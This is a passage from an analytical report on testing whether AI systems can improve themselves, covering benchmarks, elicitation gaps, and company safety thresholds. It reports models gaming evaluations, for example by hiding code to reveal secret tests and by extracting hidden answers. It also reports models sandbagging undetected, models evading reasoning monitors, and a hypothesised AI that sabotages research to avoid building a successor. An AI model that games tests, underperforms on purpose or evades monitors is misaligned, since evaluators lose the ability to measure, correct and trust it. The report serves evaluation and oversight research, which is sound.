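| RSI Bench | Up to 12 H100-hours | A working solution and a script that scores progress | 29.7% of the gap closed |
| PostTrainBench | 10 hours on one H100 | A small model and a target benchmark | 23.2%, against 51.1% for the developers' versions |
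| METR's time horizons | Minutes to days of skilled-human work | A clear task with a checkable answer | 50% success on tasks of 27 hours |
| TasteVal | 40 H100-hours | Data, a scoring method and a coding agent | 2.3 times the experts' efficiency |

A research project inside an AI company can last months, and its goal may change along the way. METR cautions that its tasks are "cleaner" than most real work and that agents do worse on messier tasks. The people whose times METR uses to measure task length also lack the background knowledge an employee would have. A 27-hour horizon therefore doesn't mean a model can replace an experienced researcher for 27 hours.

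Estimates based on benchmarks may differ greatly from results in real work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares estimates based on METR's benchmark with task lengths that OpenAI and Google recorded in their own work. At an 80% success rate, the estimates were 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's.

None of the tests comes close to the scale of training a leading model. A training run that uses 10,000 chips for 30 days takes 7.2 million chip-hours, 600,000 times what an RSI Bench task allows. Methods that help a small model may not help a large one, and researchers have little room for mistakes at that scale. But an agent working inside a company might have far more computing power than these tests allow, and a low score could partly reflect that limit.

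### The Shanghai assessments

The Shanghai AI Laboratory has assessed models against explicit limits for "uncontrolled AI R&D". *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) defines red lines, which mark intolerable outcomes, and yellow lines, which are early warnings. A model below the yellow line is in the green zone and can go into routine use with monitoring. A model in the yellow zone needs stronger safeguards, and developers must suspend the development or use of a model in the red zone.

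The laboratory tested 18 models, including GPT-4o, o4-mini and Claude Sonnet 4, and none crossed the yellow line for uncontrolled AI research. The test examined whether a model appears to share its developers' goals while secretly pursuing a different one. It did not measure research skill, so an honest model that was excellent at AI research could stay in the green zone, and leaving that zone would not require any research skill.

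Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) came closer to testing for self-improvement in a February version of the same report. They evaluated newer models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. They kept the test of deception and added one for "misevolution", in which an agent picks up unsafe habits through its memory or creates and reuses harmful tools. They also observed agents on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, where they could absorb material from other users.

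The agents continued to cheat on goals and reuse unsafe tools at "non-negligible levels", and safety reminders in their instructions gave only superficial protection. Activity on Moltbook did not appear to make the agents less safe. These tests start with an agent that can change itself through memory and tools, and measure whether the changes are dangerous. They put no upper bound on how much more capable the agent could become, so even a perfect result would not support a claim that it cannot improve itself.

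### What high and low scores imply

A high score on a test of research skill shows that a system can do some of the work of building a successor, but not that it can do all of it or has access to the necessary computers and models. After such a score, the developer can no longer argue that the system lacks the skill for that part of the work, and would need to rely on restrictions instead. If the test produces a better training method and the company adopts it, the company's development process as a whole has improved itself.

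The meaning of a mixed set of scores depends on the claim being tested. A system needs every essential skill to build each new generation without people, so its weakest skill could stop it. The 6.2% on pre-training and the failures to design useful evaluations are relevant to that claim. But a single skill may be enough to exceed the limit in an inability claim. For example, an agent that is good at post-training could improve its successor while people handle pre-training. The system's best area therefore matters more than its average for an inability claim, and RSI Bench's overall figure of 29.7% is the wrong number to use.

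A low score supports a claim of inability only if the system is used with a scaffold similar to the one in the test, no more computing power, and no better help from people. The model must also have neither hidden its ability nor failed for reasons unrelated to skill. The score applies only to the system tested, and because time horizons are doubling every 3.6 months, it is weak evidence about the next generation of models.

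A low score on such a test is weak evidence that a system cannot improve itself. GPT-4 had about 3% of the experts' efficiency on TasteVal. Yet Voyager and STOP both made gains with GPT-4 as their underlying model, without needing it to design machine-learning experiments.

A tester could use such cases to set a threshold by running improvement loops with older models and finding the weakest one that still makes gains. The tester would then refuse to clear any system that scores at least as high as that model on the research test. If that model were GPT-4, the tester could not use TasteVal to clear any of today's leading models.

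## Why a low test score may not show inability

One verified success proves that a system can improve itself, but failures only put an upper bound on how often it could succeed. That bound holds only if the verifier tested the system well and the system tried.

### What a run of failures can establish

Suppose a verifier makes 135 attempts to get a system to improve itself beyond the stated limit, as many attempts as RSI Bench gives each model, and all of them fail. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance of n failures in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. At 95% confidence, the highest rate still compatible with the result is the one that makes this chance 5%:

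(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

For 135 attempts, that rate is 2.2%. The verifier can rule out higher rates but not lower ones.

A low success rate can still matter. A system with a true rate of 0.1% would fail all 135 attempts 87% of the time. Over 1,000 attempts, it would succeed at least once with probability 1 − 0.999^1,000, or 63%. A company that runs many copies of an agent could make 1,000 attempts quickly, and one success may be enough, because the company can keep and copy the improved version. To bring the upper limit down to 0.1%, the verifier would need about 3,000 attempts with no successes. At 12 H100-hours per attempt, that would take 36,000 H100-hours.

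The calculation assumes that the attempts are independent, but repeated attempts at the same task often have the same result. If RSI Bench's three attempts at each task always matched, the verifier would effectively have only 45 results, and the upper limit would rise to 6.4%. A fault in the setup can be a bigger problem. If the scaffold cuts off every long-running program, all 135 attempts may fail for that reason alone, and the verifier would then learn almost nothing about the system's skill.

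The calculation also assumes that the tasks represent what the system would face later. A determined developer would look for the easiest gains rather than pick tasks at random, and would change their approach after each failure, so their success rate could be far higher than the average in the test.

*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) counts a model as able to solve a task only if it succeeds in at least two of its runs, to exclude lucky guesses. This rule is sensible for comparing models, but a test of whether a system can improve itself must count even one lucky success once a fresh measurement confirms the gain, because the system has still improved.

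### The elicitation gap

Repeating a poorly designed test doesn't correct the design. The elicitation gap is the difference between the ability a model shows on a test and the ability it would show with better prompts, better tools, more computing time or fine-tuning (a short round of further training). *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of how academic papers report AI capabilities, argues that unless a claim about a model's ability specifies how the testers elicited that ability, it is only a claim about one test setup. It cites a 2024 finding by METR that, on certain agent tasks, differences in elicitation mattered much more than differences between model versions.

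Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, made an early attempt to measure such gains on a common scale. They asked how much more computing power a developer would have to spend on training to get the same improvement without the new technique:

compute-equivalent gain = training compute needed without the technique / training compute used with it.

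Most of the reviewed techniques had a gain above 5, and some were above 20. Asking a model to reason step by step had a gain above 9 on many benchmarks and required no additional training. Fine-tuning a small model to use tools such as a calculator and a search engine let it beat GPT-3 on several benchmarks, although GPT-3 had used about 20 times as much training compute. Fine-tuning typically took less than 1% of the compute used for the original training.

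Davidson and colleagues took their figures from other papers and ran no experiments, so the individual estimates are rough. Many of the gains were also narrow. The estimated gain from one kind of fine-tuning was more than 3,900 for following instructions, but there was no gain on many other language tasks. Developers have since built several of these techniques into their models, so the 2023 figures don't measure how much a current test misses.

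McFadyen and colleagues, most of them at the UK AI Security Institute, measured how computing time affects more recent models. They tested six models released between May 2025 and March 2026, all with the same simple scaffold. They raised the limit on tokens, the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes, and let the models submit more than one answer.

| Benchmark | Usual limit and new limit (tokens) | Gain from the higher limit (percentage points) | Gain from repeated answers (percentage points) |
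|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 and 5 million | 11.9 | 17.3 |
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million and 10 million | 11.7 | 6.4 |
| TerminalBench (computer tasks by text command) | 7.3 million and 10 million | 1.3 | 10.4 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 16 million and 30 million | 0.3 | 14.4 |

These are averages over the six models, and the two kinds of gain overlap, so adding them would overstate the total. The FrontierMath figures come from only 12 problems. The researchers counted a run as successful if any of its answers was right, so part of the gain depends on someone being able to pick out the right answer.

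That condition often holds in a self-improvement loop, because the loop scores every change. Feedback can greatly increase the gain from repeated attempts. On Humanity's Last Exam, answering repeatedly raised models' scores by 9.3 points without feedback and by 25.2 points when they were told after each answer whether it was right. A test that allows one attempt without feedback therefore poorly represents a loop that allows hundreds of attempts with feedback.

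McFadyen and colleagues also found that newer models generally made better use of large token budgets, so a test with a fixed budget may miss more of what models can do as they advance. On TerminalBench, all six models were still improving noticeably at the 10-million-token limit. A score that is still rising when the test stops is only a lower bound on what the model can do. Even a score that has levelled off may not show the model's limit, because a time limit or poor handling of long tasks can also stop it from rising.

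Poor elicitation can also cause the opposite error, overstating a system's ability to improve itself. If the system starts with a clumsy prompt, it may gain 10 points by writing itself a better one. That is a real improvement, but a verifier who had started with a good prompt would have recorded a higher initial score and a smaller gain. The verifier should therefore specify the starting scaffold as part of the claim, and test whether a better scaffold makes the system better at improving itself.

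### Safety margins and retesting

Testers cannot try every prompt and tool, and people will invent new ones after the test. Davidson and colleagues propose starting protective measures at a level of ability below the one considered dangerous. This "safety buffer" allows for ability that testers failed to bring out and for the time until the next test.

The time that a buffer provides depends on how fast AI is advancing. Let h be the time horizon measured in a test, L the horizon considered dangerous, and e the factor by which better elicitation might raise the measured figure. If horizons keep doubling every 3.6 months, as Kinniment and colleagues estimate, a company's models will reach the dangerous level after about

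3.6 × log₂(L / (e × h)) months.

Suppose the dangerous level is 108 hours and a model scores 27 hours. Without an elicitation gap, the company has two doublings left, or 7.2 months. If better elicitation could double the score, it has only one, or 3.6 months. If a full round of testing takes a month, the next round should begin within 2.6 months, and sooner if a new model or a much better scaffold appears first.

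The weak point in this calculation is e, since it includes techniques that don't exist yet. The gains Davidson and colleagues found varied so much that a buffer based on a typical technique would not have covered the largest ones.

A low score is weaker evidence of inability if the system is skilled at AI research, because such a system can develop better ways of eliciting its own abilities. According to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), one company tests its models with the tools and scaffolds that an attacker might currently use, and its safety framework considers whether automated AI research could lead to further enhancements. The review praised the company for recognising this possibility but found too little detail on how it affects the assessment.

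### Cheating and the GPT-5.6 Sol evaluation

A score also depends on what the testers count as a success. METR (2026) evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, and found that it cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same scaffold. METR counts a model as cheating when it exploits a flaw in the test environment or uses a method that the task forbids. In one task, GPT-5.6 Sol hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed information about the secret tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

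The estimated time horizon depended heavily on how METR treated these attempts:

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure, METR's usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | More than 270 hours | Not reported |

METR considers none of these figures a robust measurement. Discarding the attempts left no data for several of the most informative long tasks, which explains the very wide interval in the middle row. Long tasks were already scarce, as The Decoder reported that only five of METR's 228 tasks were designed to take people 16 hours or more.

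Counting cheating as failure avoids giving a model credit for work it didn't do. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* notes that this rule put GPT-5.6 Sol roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6. But a model that cheated might have been able to solve the task honestly, and the resulting score doesn't reflect that. The rule is therefore cautious for claims that a model is highly capable, but the least cautious of the three rules for claims that a model is incapable.

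METR nevertheless concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol would not enable fully automated AI research, and OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) rated the model below the company's "High" threshold for self-improvement. METR based its conclusion on OpenAI's other benchmark results and on the long-term trend, which suggested that the model was not far ahead of its competitors. The conclusion may well be right, but it depends on an expectation about the pace of progress, because the test did not produce a usable upper limit.

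### Test awareness and sandbagging

METR also observed GPT-5.6 Sol reasoning about the test environment. A model that recognises a test can behave differently during it, for example by sandbagging, which means deliberately scoring below its ability. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes several ways this could happen. A model might hide a dangerous ability for strategic reasons, a developer might train it to fool evaluators, or a developer might try to remove a dangerous ability but only suppress it.

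OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra, a later model, could underperform on tests without detection when testers instructed it to.

One way to look for sandbagging comes from psychologists who examine people suspected of faking memory loss. Someone who doesn't know the answers to four-option questions will get about a quarter right by guessing. A much lower score suggests that the person knows the right answers and is avoiding them. *Option-Order Randomisation Reveals a Distributional Position Attractor in Prompted Sandbagging* (2026) reports no such scores in any of 12 tests of small language models told to underperform. A capable model could also imitate the scores and answer patterns of a weaker one, so a normal-looking result doesn't rule out sandbagging.

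Developers can also read a model's written reasoning or use probes, which are simple programs that look for signs of deception in its internal activity. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) notes that probes work differently from model to model and have trouble recognising new kinds of deception. METR found it reassuring that OpenAI had noticed and reported GPT-5.6 Sol's misbehaviour, but warned that if future models misbehave less visibly, they may have learned to avoid detection.

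Taylor and colleagues staged a contest to test how well these methods work together. One team prepared five models. Two were sandbaggers, which did badly on certain tests unless the question included a secret password. The password let the team confirm that these models still had the ability. The other three were honest but had distracting habits, such as overusing double negatives. A second team had 160 person-hours to identify the sandbaggers by reading transcripts, trying different prompts and using probes. It classified only one of the five models correctly, suspecting all three honest models and missing one of the sandbaggers. With 80 more hours and permission to train the models, it got two right.

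Fine-tuning was much better at removing sandbagging than at identifying it. After training on a single correct answer to a question from the test, both sandbaggers performed at their full ability. The same training also raised the scores of some honest models, so a higher score did not prove that a model had been sandbagging. That ambiguity hardly matters for an inability claim, because the verifier needs to know how well the model can perform, whatever kept its score down before.

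Taylor and colleagues recommend that developers use this kind of training for now, but they tested it under favourable conditions. A model with a password may be easier to unlock than one that has its own reasons to underperform and resists the training. The training worked only with examples from the test in question, and training the models not to refuse requests didn't work. The tests had clear correct answers, whereas a research project that lasts for months may have no correct example to copy. The researchers could not estimate how often the method would fail, because they had only ten models across a practice round and the final contest, and a single team of investigators.

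Fine-tuning can also teach a model something new, and then the higher score doesn't show what the original model could do. *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026) uses "elicitation" for training that makes a model more reliable at things it could already do, and "creation" for training that makes new behaviour possible. If the inability claim allows the system or its users to train the weights, abilities created by training count too. If the claim assumes frozen weights, the fine-tuned score may be too high, but that error would lead a verifier to reject a safe system rather than clear a dangerous one.

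### Reluctance to build a successor

Some systems might be able to improve themselves but decline to. Salib (2024) argues in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* that this would be common. Salib uses words such as "want" and "fear" as metaphors for how a goal-directed system would act.

The usual argument is that a capable AI would improve itself because greater ability helps with almost any goal. Salib replies that a more capable successor could threaten the AI that builds it, just as advanced AI could threaten people, because the successor may have different goals and be better at achieving them.

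Copying the original AI's training goal doesn't ensure that its successor will share its values. In Salib's example, developers reward an AI for making paper clips, and it learns to value bending metal into clips. It then trains a successor with the same reward. The successor discovers that casting clips is faster and learns to value casting. It makes more paper clips, but by the first AI's standards it wastes the metal. The first AI can't copy its learned goal into the successor either, because that goal is spread across billions of weights that nobody knows how to interpret.

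The argument then depends on the order in which AI systems acquire abilities. Most people can understand why a more powerful AI might be dangerous, few can build a better AI, and nobody knows how to guarantee an advanced AI's goals. Salib expects AI systems to acquire these abilities in the same order. A system would then recognise the danger before it could improve itself, and would wait to do so until it could guarantee its successor's goals. Salib predicts that progress would level off for a time at roughly human ability, at least if AI systems had any influence over it.

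*Won’t AIs fix their own flaws as they get smarter?*, from If Anyone Builds It, takes the opposite view and argues that AI systems able to improve themselves probably will, because being smarter helps them get what they want. Salib accepts that advantage but thinks the risk to the system's goals would often outweigh it. A system that expects its developers to replace it could still find the risk worth taking, because it might prefer a successor that probably shares its goals to one that people design without its help.

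Many improvements also carry little risk to a system's goals. An agent can write a better search tool or run on faster chips without training a new model. Salib answers that building better hardware would be slow and visible, and that even a large increase in speed could change how a system behaves. That answer is less convincing for scaffold edits and skill libraries, which need no new hardware.

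Salib's argument also doesn't cover systems that have no view of their own goals, which Salib acknowledges people could use to build better AI. Current models do such work on request, as Claude Sonnet 5 did in the trial with Opus 4.8. That trial showed no sign of the reluctance Salib predicts, but it doesn't refute the argument, which is about systems that pursue their own goals.

If some AI systems were reluctant to improve themselves, testers could easily mistake them for incapable ones. Salib suggests that an AI might try to slow human research by corrupting data, adding bugs or producing misleading results. The same conduct would look like poor work on a test of AI research skill.

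Salib assumes that the system has the technical ability to improve itself and argues that it has a reason not to. That reason would disappear once the system learned how to control its successor's goals, and Salib expects self-improvement to resume then. People might also remove the reluctance sooner through new instructions or fine-tuning. A claim that a system cannot improve itself covers everything the system could do, including what it currently declines to do, so a verifier has to treat a reluctant system as a capable one.

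## How AI companies decide whether a model has crossed the line

AI companies have to decide whether to release a model before they have conclusive evidence about its abilities. The largest companies have set capability thresholds, levels of ability at which they say they will apply stronger safeguards. They publish their verdict on each new model in a system card, a report on how they tested the model and what protections they added. In July 2026, OpenAI rated all three of its new models below its first threshold for self-improvement. By November, it had rated a newer model above that threshold.

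### The thresholds

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) lists AI self-improvement as one of three kinds of dangerous ability, alongside biological and chemical capabilities and cybersecurity. The category covers any ability "to accelerate AI research, including to increase the system's own capability", so a model that only helps people work faster also counts. There are two levels:

| Level | What the model can do | What OpenAI must do |
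|---|---|---|
| High | Have the same effect as giving every OpenAI researcher "a highly performant mid-career research engineer assistant", compared with how they worked in 2024 | Apply security controls that meet its High standard |
| Critical | Fully automate AI research and development. One sign is "a superhuman research-scientist agent". The other is a new generation of model in a fifth of the time that equal progress took in 2024, sustained for several months | Halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards and security controls |

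As an example of a generation, OpenAI gives the step from its model o1 to its model o3, sped up to four weeks.

OpenAI's High level describes a model's effect on the company's workforce. The same model would have a smaller effect if researchers seldom used it, or if they had too few chips to run the experiments it proposed. Nobody can rerun the company's 2024 research with a new model to measure the difference directly.

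OpenAI sets fewer specific requirements for a model that reaches High in self-improvement than for one that reaches High in cybersecurity. For self-improvement, it lists only security controls, which protect a model from theft and tampering but don't stop the company from using it to build a successor. For cybersecurity, it also requires safeguards against misuse before an external release, and against misbehaviour by the model itself before large-scale internal use. OpenAI treats High as an early milestone, by which it should have made significant progress on the safety research and security needed for Critical.

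A group of OpenAI leaders called the Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards. The company's leadership accepts or rejects the recommendations, and a committee of its board oversees the decisions.

Google DeepMind calls its thresholds Critical Capability Levels. A model that reaches one may pose a heightened risk of severe harm unless the company adds protections. Flynn, King and Dragan (2025) explain in *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* that the levels for machine-learning research concern models that could accelerate AI development "to potentially destabilizing levels". Before launching a model that has reached a relevant level, Google reviews a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough in a stated setting. For the advanced machine-learning research levels, it has extended these reviews to large internal deployments. This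 matters for self-improvement because a model used only inside the company can still speed up the development of its successor.

In April 2026, Google added Tracked Capability Levels in some domains to spot and assess less extreme risks sooner. A lower level gives more warning, but a model below it may still have some of the ability it tracks.

Anthropic's 2025 policy also had two thresholds for AI research. A model reached the lower one if it could fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher. It reached the upper one if it could compress two years of average progress into one year. That is a doubling of speed, whereas the second sign of OpenAI's Critical level is a fivefold increase.

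When Anthropic assessed Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, the model scored so well on most of the company's automated tests for the lower threshold that they could no longer rule the ability out. Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 of its own staff, none of whom thought that better tools could enable the model to replace an entry-level researcher within three months.

Employees see a model do real work, including the messy parts that benchmarks leave out. But only 16 answered, and even if Anthropic had picked them at random, the result would be compatible, at 95% confidence, with 17% of its staff holding the opposite view. The 16 employees also work for the company that wants to release the model. And the question was about replacing a colleague, which a model might be unable to do even if it could write training data that improves its successor.

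### OpenAI's tests

OpenAI has had to replace its tests as models improved. In December 2025, it assessed GPT-5.2 with four self-improvement tests called OpenAI PRs, MLE-Bench, PaperBench and OPQA. In July 2026, it introduced a new set with the GPT-5.6 models, explaining that an older test, Monorepo-Bench, was becoming saturated and that some OPQA problems were impossible to solve under the test conditions.

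Impossible problems make a test falsely reassuring. If a fifth of the problems have no solution, even a perfect model scores only 80%, so no model can reach a cut-off of 85%.

The new set has five tests, which OpenAI used again for GPT-6 Astra in September:

| Test | Task | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Internal Research Debugging | Fix 41 real faults in OpenAI's experiments, which took experienced researchers hours to days | Share of faults solved |
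| KernelGen 1P | Write fast low-level code for OpenAI's own chips | Correctness, and speed compared with a baseline |
| NanoGPT | Train a small language model to a set standard as quickly as possible on one H100 | Share of the baseline's training time saved |
| PostTrainBench Lite | Post-train a small model for a target benchmark in five hours on one H100 | Share of the gap to the developer's own version closed |
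| MLE-Bench Revised | Solve 72 machine-learning problems, many from public competitions | Rank among a set of strong reference solutions |

None of these tests directly measures whether a model has reached the High level. That would require comparing the output of researchers who have the model with that of researchers who have human assistants. OpenAI uses the tests as indirect evidence, and what each can show depends on how its results are scored.

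OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) explains why the company tests debugging. Faults in experiments waste computing power and delay results, and finding them mostly requires searching through a lot of information. OpenAI therefore expects progress in debugging to be an early sign of progress in research generally. The test includes six tasks in which the model must rediscover misbehaviour or faulty training environments without knowing what to look for.

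In the NanoGPT test, the score is

(baseline time − new time) / baseline time.

The best human solution scores 72.38%, so it trains the model about 3.6 times as fast as the baseline. Doubling that speed would raise the score only to 86.2%, so a modest rise near the top of the scale can reflect a large advance in research. OpenAI cautions that the test doesn't demonstrate the ability to design and run the pre-training of a leading model.

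OpenAI caps scores on PostTrainBench Lite at 100%, which an agent gets for matching the developer's own post-trained version of the model, so the score doesn't show whether an agent did better than that. In the full *PostTrainBench*, an agent's version of Gemma-3-4B beat Google's own at function calling, but the capped formula would score a result like that as a tie. The Lite version also halves the time limit, from ten hours to five.

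MLE-Bench Revised has an elicitation gap built into its scoring. OpenAI first produces the reference solutions with software that spends extra computing time on each problem, then runs the model under test without that software and ranks its solutions against the reference set. This makes the test harder to saturate, but the score understates what a developer could achieve with the model, because a developer who wanted to improve a system would use the extra computing time.

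### From below High to High

OpenAI released its three GPT-5.6 models, Sol, Terra and Luna, in July 2026 and rated all of them below High. OpenAI reported that Sol and Terra were better than earlier models at preparing training data and running experiments, but often fell back on a narrow set of strategies. They could not yet reliably design a full post-training method for different models and goals.

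METR's opinion that Sol would not enable fully automated AI research is outside evidence that Sol was below Critical, which OpenAI defines as full automation. It doesn't show that Sol was below High, because a model could help every researcher as much as a mid-career assistant would and still be far from automating research.

GPT-6 Astra followed on 3 September. It solved 78.05% of the debugging tasks, which OpenAI described as below its "indicative threshold" for High. That is 32 of 41 faults, so a model must solve at least 33 to reach the threshold. With so few tasks, an equally skilled model could easily have solved a few more of a different 41. If the 41 faults are a random sample of all such faults, the 95% confidence interval for the score is about 63% to 88%.

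Sandbagging adds to the uncertainty. The framework requires testing that overcomes it, or a conservative upper bound on what the model would score if it were trying. OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra could underperform without detection when told to. That doesn't mean it did so on the debugging test, but an upper bound that allowed for even one deliberate failure would be 80.5%.

Five days after the release, Fortune (2026) reported figures from OpenAI that seem hard to reconcile with a rating below High. In mid-August, OpenAI's research organisation used 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday. OpenAI also announced that it had met its goal of an "automated research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction.

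The published figure of about three agents per researcher doesn't show whether the agents were as useful as one assistant per researcher, because a workday of effort can produce anything from a breakthrough to nothing. If agents' work simply added up, each of the 3.1 agent-workdays would have to be worth about a third of a mid-career engineer's day to match that engineer. The figure is also an average, whereas the High level refers to every researcher.

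Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* reports that people at OpenAI still set priorities, assess results and decide whether to develop or deploy systems. This is some evidence that OpenAI's systems have not reached the Critical threshold, but it doesn't show that they are below High, because the High threshold assumes that people direct the work.

On 17 November, OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes the company's finding that Astra meets the High threshold for self-improvement and Sol does not. Astra was the first model at that level OpenAI released externally, though the company may have had an earlier one internally.

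GPT-6 Astra was rated below High. Its successor, released only 75 days later, was rated High, and the two models' scores on RSI Bench differ by less than five points.

OpenAI applied what it called its strongest safeguards yet to both GPT-6.2 models, and strengthened its internal protections against misuse and unauthorised behaviour by the models. Mowshowitz credits OpenAI for openly admitting the High rating, but doubts that the extra monitoring and alignment checks would be enough in the cases that matter most. GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising tests than GPT-6 Astra, and in some tests was better at evading monitors that read its reasoning.

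A model that recognises a test can hide a skill but can't fake one without cheating, so the finding that Astra reached High is fairly secure. The rating also implies that Astra is below Critical, but that conclusion depends on whether the tests revealed everything the model can do.

Some of the protections most relevant to self-improvement came from the framework's cybersecurity category. When OpenAI concluded that GPT-6 Astra might reach Critical in cybersecurity, it tightened internal security. It encrypted copies of the model and monitored all use of the model with tools, with staff on call to stop the work. It also required an alignment evaluation and a period of restricted use before wider internal release. These measures make it harder for a model to work on its successor unobserved, but a model equally skilled at AI research and poor at hacking would not have triggered them.

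OpenAI's framework requires the company to halt development after a Critical finding until it has specified adequate safeguards. When GPT-6 Astra was rated Critical for cybersecurity, OpenAI designed safeguards, judged them sufficient and released the model. A Critical rating for self-improvement might likewise lead to new safeguards and a short delay.

### Objections to the Critical level

Critics of OpenAI's framework argued in May 2026 that the Critical level would take effect too late, that nobody could measure it, and that the company should not be the one to judge.

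The objection about timing applies mainly to the second sign, fivefold acceleration sustained for several months. If "several" means six, OpenAI would have made 30 months of progress at its 2024 pace before the sign appeared. At four weeks per generation, it would have produced about six generations of models in those six months. A company that sped up to four times its 2024 pace and stayed there would never show the sign.

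OpenAI could answer that the sustained acceleration is only a backstop, since it calls the superhuman research agent a "leading indicator" and either sign is enough. But the critics point out that even this sign appears only after a model has overtaken human researchers, and the framework includes no test for it. Existing results could support either verdict. Claude Opus 5.5's lead over the experts in *TasteVal* might count as superhuman, but Fable 5's weak judgement of proposals in *TASTE* might count as disqualifying.

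The layout of OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) supports the complaint. The card has separate sections on tests for Critical biological and Critical cybersecurity capabilities. For self-improvement, it has a section on tests for High capability and one on "additional informational assessments", but none on tests for Critical capability.

The acceleration is hard to measure too. The framework doesn't define how much better a new generation must be, or how to compare one step between models with another. Epoch, a research institute, estimates that better algorithms halve the computing power needed for pre-training every 4.5 to 14.3 months (95% confidence interval). If OpenAI compared two such estimates, one for 2024 and one for the present, with independent errors of that size, a true fivefold acceleration could look like anything from about 2 to about 11 times. Much of the recent progress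 has come from post-training, which researchers measure even less precisely.

The critics noted that outside organisations had tested GPT-5.5 for biological and cybersecurity risks and for sandbagging, but not for self-improvement. OpenAI partly filled this gap in July by including METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, although METR had to rely largely on results OpenAI supplied. The self-improvement section of the GPT-6 Astra card describes five company tests and no outside evaluation.

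OpenAI also allows itself to lower its required safeguards if another developer releases a comparable system without comparable protections. It must acknowledge the change publicly, keep its safeguards stronger than the competitor's, and conclude that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk. But OpenAI makes that last assessment itself, when it has the most to gain from finding no meaningful increase.

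### A fixed limit

The critics proposed replacing the Critical level with a numerical threshold. OpenAI would halt once METR's 50% time horizon passed two months, as judged by an independent body. They chose two months because a good researcher working without AI needs about that long to produce a paper for NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. They conceded the figure was somewhat arbitrary, but cared more about committing to one in advance.

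Two months of full-time work is about 333 hours. If time horizons keep growing at the pace METR reported in November 2026, models will reach that limit in about 13 months. Two months counted around the clock is 1,440 hours, which models would reach in almost 21 months. METR counts working time, so 333 hours is the natural reading, but the rule would have to specify working time.

Measurement is a bigger difficulty. METR's estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol varied so much with how METR treated the model's cheating that progress at the current pace would take over 16 months to get from the lowest figure to the highest. When METR discarded the cheating attempts, its best estimate was about eight months short of the limit, but the confidence interval included the limit. A rule based on the best estimate would have let OpenAI continue, while a rule based on the upper end of the interval would have halted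 it immediately.

Testers would also need tasks that take a skilled person two months. Having five people each complete one such task would take ten months of paid work in total.

Even an accurate time horizon would be an imperfect trigger. It measures success at well-defined tasks, mostly in software, so it could pass two months while models still chose poor research questions. AI systems could also improve themselves by other routes before the time horizon reached two months. Voyager and STOP made gains with GPT-4 long before it reached an hour.

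OpenAI has replaced its tests, which is a good argument for leaving some room for judgement. If the company had defined its 2025 threshold as a score on Monorepo-Bench, the test would have become uninformative in just over a year. A high cut-off on OPQA might have been impossible to reach. METR also relied on judgement when its measurement of GPT-5.6 Sol failed, and gave its reasons.

But an outside body, rather than the developer, could weigh many kinds of evidence. And a company could apply even a fixed number dishonestly, by choosing a convenient way to score cheating. The critics' case for an independent judge is therefore stronger than their case for a particular number. A number could still serve as a default, so that a developer whose model exceeded it would have to stop unless the outside body found specific evidence that the figure was misleading. This would put the burden of proof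 on the developer, as the Beijing red lines require.

### What a rating below High leaves open

Companies set these thresholds to decide when to add safeguards, and a model can improve itself considerably without reaching one. Comparing OpenAI's High level with the parts of a testable inability claim shows how much the rating leaves out:

| Part of an inability claim | OpenAI's High level |
|---|---|
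| The exact system, including its scaffold and successors | A model, in whatever tools OpenAI's researchers use |
| What the system may reach and change | Not specified |
| Budget and time allowed | Not specified |
| Tasks that measure the gain | OpenAI's research as a whole |
| Largest gain tolerated | Anything worth less than one mid-career assistant per researcher |
| Reliability of the verdict | Not specified |

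A model below the High threshold can still add a lot of research labor. If it is worth half an assistant to each of a company's 1,000 researchers, for example, the company has gained the equivalent of 500 research engineers. If this added labor makes the next model more capable, the company's development process has improved itself.

The GPT-5.6 system card contains an example of self-improvement below the threshold. In August 2026, OpenAI added a description of GPT-Red, a model that attacks other models to find their weaknesses. GPT-Red learns by self-play, in which models train by competing against each other, and OpenAI says it can "self-improve over training". The same card rates all three GPT-5.6 models below High. The two statements are compatible because GPT-Red is a separate model with a narrow skill.

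OpenAI then used this method to train GPT-6 Astra to resist malicious instructions hidden in material an agent reads. OpenAI reports that resistance to these attacks rose from 96.23% to 99.79%. One of OpenAI's AI systems had helped make the company's next model more reliable, but that model's self-improvement rating was still below High.

The rating also covers one model at a time, while a company can combine several. Tang and colleagues found that a small model gained more from skills developed by a larger one than from its own. GPT-6.2 Sol might similarly improve with a skill library written by GPT-6.2 Astra, and Sol's rating below High doesn't rule that out.

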